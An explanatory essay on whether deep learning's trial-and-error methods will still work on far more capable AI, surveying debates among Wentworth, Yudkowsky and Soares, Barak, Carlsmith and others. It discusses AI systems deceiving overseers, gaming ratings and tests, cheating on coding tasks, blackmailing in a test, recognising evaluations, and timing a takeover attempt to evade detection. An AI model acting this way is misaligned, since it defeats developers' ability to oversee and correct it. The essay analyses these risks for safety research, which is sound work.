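# Will the experimental methods of deep learning carry over to far more capable AI systems?

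## What are the experimental methods of deep learning, and what would it mean for them to carry over?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks on large collections of data. A neural network is a chain of simple mathematical operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters. Large language models have billions of them, and a few have a trillion or more. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system down into an architecture (the arrangement of the operations), a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a number that training reduces, the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. In its simplest form the learning rule is

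θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the parameters at step t, L for the loss, and ∇L for the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. Each step therefore moves the parameters a little way downhill. The size of the step, η, is the learning rate. It is an example of a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose before training begins.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, human raters or an automatic procedure score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers compare the resulting models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks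 scored in a fixed way.

Researchers can inspect every number in this process, but with little theory to guide them, they mostly cannot predict which architecture, data or hyperparameters will give the best model. They find out through intuition, small experiments, measured scores and scaling up, an approach that may be called the empirical method. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, concede that practitioners still train networks with methods they discovered largely by trial and error.

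### The research loop in one example

One example of the method is a small change to the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Each layer of a Transformer contains a feed-forward block, which multiplies its input x by a matrix of parameters, sets the negative numbers in the result to zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix: max(0, xW₁)W₂. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the first matrix and ReLU with a gate. The gated block multiplies the input by two separate matrices, applies a smooth function to one of the results, and multiplies the two together entry by entry, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. When that function is Swish, the block becomes (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, known as SwiGLU. The gate came from a 2016 paper on other networks, and the idea that it might help in a Transformer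 was a hunch.

Shazeer then needed a fair comparison with an unmodified baseline model. The gated block has three matrices where the ordinary one has two, so he narrowed the gated block from 3,072 units to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation equal. He trained each design in four short runs of 65,536 steps to see how much results varied by chance. On text the models had not seen, the baseline's loss was 1.997 and SwiGLU's was 1.944, while repeat runs of the same design differed by about 0.01 or less.

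An ablation removes one part of a design to see what that part contributes. The other variants in the paper amount to an ablation. The loss was 1.994 with the Swish curve but no gate, hardly better than the baseline. It was 1.960 with the gate but no curve, so most of the gain came from the gate.

Shazeer then trained each design for eight times as long. SwiGLU kept its lead over the baseline, with a loss of 1.636 against 1.677. GELU, another ungated curve, had beaten the baseline in the short runs but finished slightly behind it in the long one. That reversal may be noise, since each design had only one long run, but reversals like it make researchers wary of short runs. Finally, Shazeer fine-tuned each model and scored it on benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, SwiGLU averaged 74.56 and the baseline 72.76. The best gated variant depended on the measure.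 One had the lowest loss, another scored highest on the older GLUE benchmark, and SwiGLU scored highest on SuperGLUE. Shazeer credited the results, "as all else, to divine benevolence," and offered no explanation for them.

Model developers went on to use SwiGLU at vastly larger scale without waiting for a proof of why it helped, and it is now the default in large language models. Six years after the experiment, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offered a partial explanation. It analysed two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions that make the mathematics tractable. In that setting, the loss after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times the starting loss, where κ, the condition number, describes how unevenly training progresses in different directions. A smaller κ allows faster training. For n random training examples with d features each, κ grows in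 proportion to n/d without the gate and to n/d² with it. In the paper's experiments on larger networks, the gate also sped up training but did little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The analysis provides real insight, but two-layer networks with random inputs are far simpler than modern language models.

Researchers rely on intuition at several points in this loop, most obviously in choosing what to try. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of building a model with three billion parameters, explains that components interact in too many ways to test every combination, so a team has to guess which experiments are worth the computing time. These guesses are often wrong. For example, adding scientific papers from arXiv, which look like ideal training text, can make small models worse, probably because the papers' style is so narrow.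 The team's rule is therefore to test every change and to change only one thing at a time.

Researchers also need judgement to decide what to measure. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on ordinary web pages because encyclopaedia prose is easier to predict, but the resulting model is not necessarily more capable. Researchers must also judge whether a result from a small test will hold in the full run. Hugging Face ran most of its architecture tests on a model with one billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens of text; the final model had three times the parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. The team's rule of thumb is that a change that hurts at small scale can be ruled out with confidence, but one that helps needs a longer trial before anyone relies on it. Even so, an unexpected problem at scale forced the team to restart the main run after a trillion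 tokens.

These experiments use a lot of computing time. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations, which together with debugging and the restart used 161,280 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), compared with 276,480 for the main run. At larger companies, the final run seems to take a smaller share of the total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest includes spending on synthetic training data and on training models that the companies never released, as well as on experiments.

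### How the loop became the norm

The best-known defence of relying on computation is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Progress then levelled off, and general methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, overtook the hand-crafted ones. Sutton was criticising the habit of building human knowledge into systems, and everything in the essay is compatible with having a theory of how training works. Many in the field nevertheless drew the broader moral that researchers should find what improves with scale and not wait to understand it.

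Ali Rahimi, then at Google, had already protested publicly against that attitude in December 2017. In his speech accepting an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for work with Ben Recht, he said that machine learning had become "alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises his charge that the field was accumulating tricks that worked well but that hardly anyone understood. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018) separates this complaint from the better-known one that researchers cannot reproduce each other's results. Shazeer's gate shows that a result can be easy to repeat and still have no explanation.

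Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, answered within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and wrong. He wrote that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had done damage, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years when no one could guarantee that training would converge, although in practice it did. He compared using only the methods one can analyse to looking for lost car keys under the street light after dropping them somewhere else.

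Events have supported LeCun's view of how to make progress. His historical examples are weaker evidence about reliability. People could build a working engine before they understood heat, but this does not show that an engine far larger than any yet built will behave like the small ones.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Google DeepMind researcher Nguyen (2026) distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear terms and assumptions), epistemic rigour (results that others can reproduce, predict and explain) and operational rigour (systems that perform reliably in use). In aeronautics, engineers test within the limits of a well-understood theory. Theory seldom sets such limits in deep learning, so operational rigour "substitutes for" understanding instead of building on it. This approach is fast because developers judge a system by the same score they train it towards. Few other sciences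 can work this way; medical researchers, for example, cannot run thousands of quick trials on patients.

One weakness of this arrangement is that a benchmark is only a proxy for what researchers want to measure. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, because they had learned the background along with the animal, and chatbots that agree with their users at the expense of the truth, because agreement earned high ratings. He does not think the present balance between theory and experiment is permanent. Earlier approaches to AI, such as hand-written logical rules or classical statistics, relied more on theory and achieved less.

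The balance between small experiments and sheer scale has shifted before. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and 2026 onward as another age of research. If he is right, hunches will again matter more than they did when scaling up a known recipe was the safest bet.

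### Findings, techniques and the loop itself

People who ask whether the methods of deep learning will carry over to stronger systems may mean any of three things, and the answers can differ.

They may be asking about findings, meaning statements about how networks behave. Some findings hold over a huge range of sizes. The best example is scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run. Other findings are specific to a particular size. For example, Hugging Face's warning about scientific papers applies especially to small models.

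Or they may mean techniques, such as the SwiGLU gate. Techniques have a poor record of carrying over, and SwiGLU is an exception that survived a great deal of selection. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) retested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase, on a model of about 220 million parameters. Most of the reported gains vanished or were no larger than the differences between repeat runs. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested 20 newer changes on models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters and found much the same. Only two changes passed a strict statistical test at the smaller size, and one of those failed at the larger size, where training broke down in all three attempts between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Most of these failures have little to do with scale,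 since the gains disappeared on models of modest size when someone else ran the comparison.

The remaining sense is whether the loop will keep working, so that experiments on stronger systems still give researchers accurate results. It is the most important of the three, because a working loop can make up for losses in the other two. If a technique stops helping at some size, researchers will see this in experiments at that size and look for another. This requires that the failure show up in something they measure and that they be able to try again. Both conditions held for the technique that broke down at 3 billion parameters. The loss stopped being a number, which nobody could miss, and researchers lost only some computing time.

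Work on capability, meaning what a system can do, usually meets them as well, because a model that cannot solve a problem gets a low score. Alignment, which means making a system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend, is harder to check because it also covers what a system must not do, including in circumstances that no test contains. Nguyen expects benchmarks to go on driving progress in capability, but holds that aligning highly capable systems depends more on clear concepts and scientific understanding. A good score on a safety test is equally consistent with a system that has the intended aims and one that behaves well under test conditions for some other reason. If systems of the second kind exist and the score cannot distinguish them from the first, running the loop more often produces more good scores but no evidence of which kind a system is.

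Nate Soares, a researcher who is pessimistic about alignment, illustrates the worry in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He imagines making Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. Bob's good conduct in the town is weak evidence, since the townspeople can still throw him out. One reader objected to Soares's wider thesis, that a science of minds should come first, by citing the Wright brothers. They found that much of the received theory of flight was wrong, gathered their own data, and worked out how to steer once their gliders flew well enough to make steering a practical problem. The objection is fair, and it shows that repeated building and testing can serve safety, but it depends on a bad glider's failures being easy to see. Much of the disagreement over experimental safety work is about whether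 the failures of advanced AI systems will be as visible and survivable as those of gliders.

### What "far more capable" may mean

In the simplest sense, a far more capable system is the same sort of network with more parameters, data or computation. Researchers can then at least plot their results against size and extend the line.

The phrase may also refer to superhuman skill, in some fields or in all of them. Nguyen describes the skills of present models as jagged, superhuman in some areas and weak in others that people find easy, so a single point at which AI overtakes people may never be identifiable. He adds that "artificial general intelligence", the usual label for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, has no settled definition, and that forecasts about it need a measurable one. Superhuman skill makes the scoring step of the loop harder. A human grader can assess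 a summary of an article she has read, but she has more trouble judging a plan whose merits she cannot follow, unless a machine can check the answer for her, as it can with a formal mathematical proof.

Finally, a more capable system might be of a different kind from today's. Developers now mostly train a model, test it and release it with its parameters fixed. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever discussed a model that would keep learning after deployment. Developers running tests before release would then be testing a system that later changes, whatever its size. But people can usually build a weak version of a new design first, which helps experimenters.

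## Why might trial and error fail on far more capable systems?

Trial and error corrects a failure only if researchers notice it and can still try again. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone have made two arguments that one of these conditions will fail as systems become more capable. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, doubts that researchers will notice the failures that matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, doubt that researchers will get a second try.

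### Failures that nobody notices

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and revise it until it works. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, builds his argument on this cycle:

1. The cycle fixes the problems that designers see and does nothing about the rest.
2. If designers can see the problems of advanced AI and keep revising, they will probably fix them, or at least avoid making them worse, and humanity will probably survive.
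3. So if AI does kill everyone, the most likely reason is that the cycle broke down somewhere.
4. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore work mainly on the ways in which it could break down.

This argument is about where to spend effort and doesn't show that the cycle will break down. It also depends on an assumption about likelihoods. Suppose, for illustration, that the cycle works in 90% of possible futures, and that disaster occurs in 5% of those and in half of the futures where the cycle breaks down. Then 4.5% of all futures end in disaster despite a working cycle and 5% end in disaster after it breaks down, so the two kinds of disaster deserve about equal attention. Wentworth's conclusion holds only if breakdowns are fairly common or developers fix nearly every serious problem they see. The second condition is doubtful, since a company racing its competitors may see a problem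 and release the system anyway.

Wentworth describes five ways trial and error could fail. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first system past the jump right without a trial. This worry is related to Jacob Steinhardt's point that larger systems can differ in kind from smaller ones. Or a system with aims of its own might behave well to deceive its developers, so they could learn nothing from its good behaviour. Both possibilities were already familiar in the field. Wentworth considers the other three more robust, partly because they do not require an unusual AI.

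His example of a hidden problem is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they also discover that the easiest way to get rid of a message is to stop the program from reporting the fault. The dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. Over time the product gets worse, because nobody looks for faults that the dashboard doesn't show.

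Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works like the executive's bonus, with people's ratings as the dashboard. It removes faults that the raters see, but it also favours whatever they systematically overlook. The model need not be cunning for this to happen, so the problem affects weak models too. (It is a close relative of reward over-optimisation, in which a measured reward goes on rising after the quality it stands for has begun to fall.)

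Trial and error might also fail because people do not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator to power his house. The design works as promised, and he shares it online. He never thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing it as a generator would not have prompted him to. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but the harm appeared only after whole populations had used it for decades. An AI adviser could suggest the missing question, but that helps only someone who can tell its good advice from bad.

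The last route is getting what one measures, an idea Wentworth takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A campaigner can use trial and error to learn which message wins a person's vote, but not to learn how to help that voter work out whether the candidate would bring about the kind of society the voter wants, because any quick measure of success would also count persuading the voter as success. In most engineering, people already know what they want, but Wentworth thinks working that out is a central part of the alignment problem.

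Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, because large organisations constantly hide problems from themselves and humanity is still here. He answers that the hidden problems do come out, usually in a disaster, and that twentieth-century technology made it hard for a disaster to kill everyone. This is a fair answer, but if hidden problems tend to surface in disasters, people can still learn from them, provided they can recover from the first disaster. Wentworth's argument therefore needs support from Yudkowsky and Soares's here.

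At least one developer has proposed a procedure close to the one he fears. Under the "bumpers" plan from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developers who find signs of misalignment rewind the fine-tuning and try again, until the model appears, as best they can tell, to be well aligned. Some simple arithmetic shows the risk. Let a be the share of attempts that produce an aligned model, m the share that produce a misaligned one, and f the chance that a misaligned model passes every check. If aligned models always pass, the chance that the model which finally passes is misaligned is

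mf / (a + mf)

If half of all attempts go well and f is 10%, this comes to about 9%. If only one attempt in ten goes well, it comes to 47%. Repeating the process makes it nearly certain that some model will eventually pass, but the fraction doesn't change as long as f stays the same. And f may rise if each new attempt responds to what the checks caught last time, which is the executive's mistake. Anthropic's plan has two safeguards against this: developers treat repeated failures of the same kind as a reason to change plans, and they keep monitoring the model after release.

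### A partial answer to Wentworth

Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agrees with Wentworth that an attempt to reach a safe superintelligence by careful iteration would probably fail, but he disputes that anyone can know in advance that it must fail. Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence", as this paragraph does, to mean an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task.

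Harms imagines a system called Yunna, about as capable as a thousand very clever people working at high speed. Its operators control how many copies run and what information they receive. It reasons in text that people can read, specialists examine its internal workings, and security staff set traps for it. It has also learned from a huge set of examples to be corrigible, meaning it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and tells them about flaws it finds in itself. The examples contain mistakes, so Yunna is only roughly corrigible. The question is whether very cautious people could work from there towards a fully corrigible system.

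Harms goes through Wentworth's list with this system in mind. A sudden jump in capability may never come, and if it does, watchful operators may notice and stop. Deception and hidden problems are less of a threat when the system works to find them. Confusion about the goal worries Harms most, but he thinks corrigibility is a simpler target than the whole of human values. He also thinks other programs could reword an AI's suggestions about corrigibility to remove persuasive phrasing, and a panel of sceptical philosophers could then check them.

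Harms then groups the five routes into three and guesses each group's chance of causing doom: 25% for capability jumps, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what to aim at or measure. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He calls this thinking out loud. If the same circumstances tended to produce all three failures, the bad cases would overlap, and the chance of escape could be as high as 30%. Even that figure applies only to a project run by exceptionally careful people.

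In the comments, Wentworth disputed the idea that Yunna would search its own mind for schemes. Training acts on a model's outputs, so it can favour text that sounds like the result of an honest search, and producing such text may be easier than searching. Harms replied with the analogy of a student learning algebra. A teacher cannot see understanding directly, but she has more and more reason to believe the student understands if the student keeps passing harder tests with her out of the room and no hidden devices. Wentworth responded that this way of reasoning mostly fails in practice. People pick something easy to observe as a stand-in for what they care about, misunderstand how the two are related, and are as likely as not to revise their beliefs in the wrong direction.

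He gave no data for this strong claim. The retests of Transformer changes in the previous section partly support him, since most of the published gains turned out not to be gains. But researchers discovered this by measuring again, which they could do because everyone accepted the same measure, the loss. No measure of whether a model has the intended aims is as widely accepted. Harms's algebra teacher has an advantage here too, because she knows the right answers.

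### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would apply even if researchers noticed every failure that occurred. They set it out in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and more fully in a page of its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*:

1. Before a certain point, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so people survive a failed test and can learn from it.
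2. After that point, a system or a group of systems could kill everyone if it preferred to, and nobody would be left to learn from the failure.
3. Conditions differ between the two periods in ways that affect behaviour, above all because the later systems have a real opportunity that the earlier ones lacked.
4. Developers can therefore test their alignment methods only in the earlier period, and the methods must then work in the later one at the first attempt.
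5. Engineers seldom get a complicated system right at the first attempt in new conditions, and those who manage it understand their system far better than AI researchers understand theirs.

They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Much of their argument relies on three analogies, each supporting a different part of it.

The story of Bob, the mock dictator of a town, is about the change in conditions. The supplement uses it to argue against convincing a weak AI that it could seize power and then training it not to. This training can only be done on systems dim enough to believe the trick. An AI that is told it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that built the weapon and knows in detail what it can do. But none of this gives a reason to expect Bob to be a tyrant. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument for that,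 about the aims that training produces.

Their spaceflight examples concern first attempts. Yudkowsky's most detailed statement of the argument, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), describes two. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so engineers could no longer send the lander corrections for this or any other mistake. In 1993 NASA lost Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because vapours from its fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during eleven months of flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and chemistry, had flown earlier probes and had tested under simulated conditions, but no test on Earth had reproduced the conditions of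 those eleven months in flight.

Two failures cannot show how often first attempts fail, and some space missions have succeeded. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points to the Moon landing, which worked because engineers had learned enough from similar but less dangerous work. He also distinguishes two claims that people tend to confuse. The first, that developers must get something right the first time, is true of many harmless acts, such as taking the first sip from a bottle of water that might contain poison. The danger depends on the second, that developers cannot learn enough beforehand to be confident. Yudkowsky would reply that AI researchers are much worse placed than NASA was, since they have no equivalent of the physics NASA relied on.

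A theory with an immense record of success can fail outside the conditions in which people tested it, as Newtonian mechanics did. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who promise humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and destruction for failing. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws could point to a great many correct predictions and only a few oddities, such as a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A regulator who refused to allow the delivery on account of Mercury would look absurd, but she would be right, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light.

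However, the error in Newton's laws grows smoothly with speed. A probe's actual kinetic energy exceeds the Newtonian figure by 0.8% at a tenth of the speed of light, by 24% at half and by about 220% at nine tenths. People who sent out faster and faster probes would see the discrepancy growing well before it ruined a delivery, but the aliens' bargain is so dangerous because it allows no intermediate flights.

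### Does gradual progress close the gap?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, believes that AI development does allow them. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he objects that Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI into two kinds, though the evidence shows a continuum. Capabilities have grown fast but steadily, and like Nguyen, he doesn't expect a single moment at which AI overtakes people. He also expects people to be using AI to defend themselves and to study later systems.

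Barak replaces the one gap with a sequence of problems, A₁ through Aₙ, and developers use what they learn from these to prepare for Aₙ₊₁. If a model along the way acquired a tendency to pursue its own aims in secret, he argues, it could cause a catastrophe without any warning only if it had no aim smaller than taking over the world, identified with its successors, and waited for one of them to act. He extends the story of Bob to include many Bobs, who start as coding assistants and rise to be interns, managers and perhaps mayors of real towns. For people to learn nothing on the way, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in his ordinary work.

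He says that current alignment methods will not be good enough for much stronger systems, and that developers may fail to improve them in time. In that case, he expects a series of failures, growing roughly exponentially in size, long before any of them could kill everyone. He has some early evidence from a paper he co-wrote, which reports a degree of covert behaviour in existing models.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) likewise finds that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain why they expect such a clean break. He suggests that they may be assuming a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Without a threshold, he thinks, using each generation of AI to help align the next could remain useful. He adds that it is far too early for the sceptics to declare victory.

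Yudkowsky replied to Barak that his own argument needs no such threshold. Even if progress is continuous, methods developed while people can learn from their failures must still work once a failure would kill the observers. He later gave the fall of France as an example. The French began to build the Maginot Line in 1929 and left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which they expected to hold up an invader for at least three days. In May 1940 the German army came through faster than that. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion following another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between them. The outcome depended on how fast the threat grew compared with how fast the French could respond. Knowing that AI progress is continuous likewise doesn't tell us whether people could respond in time.

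Others in the thread argued that even slow progress might bring no warning, because a system hiding its aims would not reveal them gradually. One of them offered a simple model. Suppose an AI's chance of succeeding in a takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI knows this and will act only when the chance reaches 23%. Its capability rises steadily, but its behaviour looks perfect for 22 days and then changes completely. A cautious company might persuade the AI that its chances were five points better than they were. The AI would then act on day 18, when its true chance of success was 18%. The true chance is below the threshold by the size of the deception, so if the threshold is 99%, a five-point deception provokes an attempt that succeeds 94% of the time. The company also does not know the threshold or how well its deception is working.

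Barak replied that this AI cares only about escape and takeover, whereas a system with bad aims would probably act on them in smaller ways that people could detect. He also pointed out that many copies would be running, at several companies, and that some would give themselves away. If each of 10,000 copies had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a visible slip, the chance that none would slip would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But copies of one model share the same parameters and tend to make the same judgements, so their slips are far from independent. Slips by different companies' models would be more independent, unless similar training had made the models alike.

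Another reply to the book, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, divides the demand that methods generalise into many smaller ones. People align a system only slightly more capable than themselves, which then aligns a slightly more capable successor, and so on. No one ever has to oversee a vastly superior mind, because the labour available for oversight grows along with capability. A critic objected in the comments that the plan assumes what it needs to prove, that the first system is trustworthy enough to start the process, when existing models still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. Alignment can also fail at a later step. If each hand-over has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that twenty in a row do so is about 36%.

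Carlsmith asks instead whether the later period has to arrive at all. It could arrive if one system became able to overpower humanity by itself, or if several could do so by coordinating. Many systems might also seek power separately, either at about the same time or one after another over a longer period. He thinks people can and should try to stop any single system from becoming this powerful, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Doing the same for a group is harder, since the defences against one powerful AI would probably consist largely of other AIs. Separate attempts spread over a long period are less dangerous than a cluster, because people have time to respond to each. On this view, "after" covers several conditions, some of which people may be able to avoid.

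### Is the argument testable?

Barak complained that no evidence from present systems seemed able to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, since all of it comes from before the gap. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more general version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask that a theory about deep learning make predictions about the systems that exist now, though they don't need to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future systems "functionally unfalsifiable".

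Yudkowsky and Soares cite the behaviour of present systems as signs that training produces alien drives. Their examples include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours, and are rare in chatbots. They compare the suspicion that friendly models hide murderous aims to the suspicion that a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits means to poison the office, which is logically possible but which no one should believe without specific evidence.

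On whether there is only "one try", Barnett and colleagues point to the large middle ground between a powerless agent and one that can easily take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, but it could not conquer the planet. They argue that AI systems will also pass through this middle ground, where people can observe problems and correct them, and that this is already happening. By their account, OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it, without finding a general solution to alignment.

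S.K. replies in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point rejoinder, that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so their not trying shows very little. This is correct as far as it goes, because a friendly model and a patient, hostile one would look the same while takeover was impossible, just as both could score well on a safety test. The same reasoning weakens the evidence from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which shows that developers can correct the faults they see in systems that could not take over.

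Researchers also disagree about which hypothesis deserves belief before the evidence comes in. Yudkowsky and Soares start with a high estimate of the probability that AI will have hostile or indifferent aims. They defend it by analogy with evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but produced creatures that like ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and colleagues think the analogy is poor because evolution can act only on a genome, which holds little information, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. A reader replied that developers choose a fairly simple loss and a rule for reducing it, rather than each adjustment, and have limited control over what results. Neither side has turned its view of training into a numerical prediction that the other accepts as a fair test.

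Some pessimists have nevertheless said what evidence would shift their views. When Barak asked, one participant in the thread named a near-zero failure rate on safety tests within a model's abilities, with almost no improper refusals, no deleted codebases and no lies in the model's written reasoning. The same person also named a complete human understanding of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. This would substantially shift the person's expectations, though probably not their overall conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, said he would see several chances to learn if, before any AI system could succeed for good, systems repeatedly schemed against their developers and got caught, for example after seizing a data centre. He does not expect this to happen.

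These answers show that the charge does not describe everyone on that side, although neither of these people wrote the book. One weakness of demanding near-zero failure rates is that a model could achieve them, whatever its aims, if it recognised when it was being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Barak's position is easier to test. He would be wrong if AI systems became dangerous without a preceding rise in the number and size of safety failures, but people might learn this too late to benefit.

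### Where the disagreement lies

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky denies ever having meant that experiments on weaker systems can teach people nothing about alignment. Critics had accused him of this for years, mostly in response to *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, and its talk of a "first critical try". The question is whether people can learn enough from such experiments. Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without the lessons of earlier probes, but it still failed.

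The alignment researcher Sam Marks, one of those critics, replied in the comments on *Irretrievability* that each level of capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can lower it substantially. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that critical tries will come and that preparation helps, but they disagree about how much. The answer depends on how closely the last systems that people can safely test resemble the first ones that could defeat people. Marks said that Yudkowsky's historical examples gave him no reason to revise his estimate. This is reasonable, because the examples provide no evidence about how closely one AI model resembles the next.

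Kokotajlo proposed treating both "first" and "critical" in "first critical try" as matters of degree. A try is more of a first the more it differs from everything before it, and more critical the less acceptable a failure would be. Developers can make a try less of a first with realistic tests, and less critical with monitoring and layers of defence. He thinks AI is harder than rocketry in one important respect, because an AI system, unlike a rocket, may try to work out whether it is being tested. If the only other obstacle were people's usual optimism about their own projects, he would give a single such try about a two in three chance of success. But he expects several tries, and with two independent tries at those odds, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (2/3)², or 56%.

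A second disagreement is about whether AI systems will be able to hide scheming well before they could take over. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies ways of controlling untrustworthy AI systems, raised this in his exchange with Barak. He used X for the level of capability at which a scheming system can reliably avoid detection, and Y for the level at which such systems could take over. If Y is well above X, researchers can study only schemers below X, and their methods must then work all the way up to Y. Just below X, they could not tell whether a treatment had stopped a model from scheming or made it slightly better at hiding. If systems instead get close to Y while their scheming is still clumsy enough to detect, researchers will have failed attempts to learn from, as Barak expects. Greenblatt called the first case pessimistic but not totally implausible. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion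 are among the hardest things to study, but still thought that work on current models would yield useful results, even if they showed that the problem gets worse with scale.

Barak and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much time there will be to learn from failures and how people would use it. Barak expects development to take a long time, with many releases by many companies. Kokotajlo agrees that progress will be continuous but expects it to be so fast that few informative failures will occur before an irreversible one. He also doubts that companies would stop after a warning. In several war games run by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, AI systems told the heads of their companies that they could not reliably align the next model, and the players in charge ordered them to carry on because competitors would not wait. Role-playing exercises are weak evidence of how real executives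 would act, but Barak also grants that people may explain away one failure after another, in which case they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

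## How well do small experiments predict large training runs?

Much of the dispute about first tries is about how closely one AI system resembles the next, larger one. Researchers have measured this resemblance for one quantity, the loss that a model reaches in pretraining. They train a range of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a run that may use hundreds of times as much computation. The best forecasts come within 1% of the measured loss. This is the strongest evidence in deep learning that what holds for small systems also holds for large ones.

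### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted what became the standard formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

In the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text isn't always predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The exponents a and b determine how fast these two terms shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

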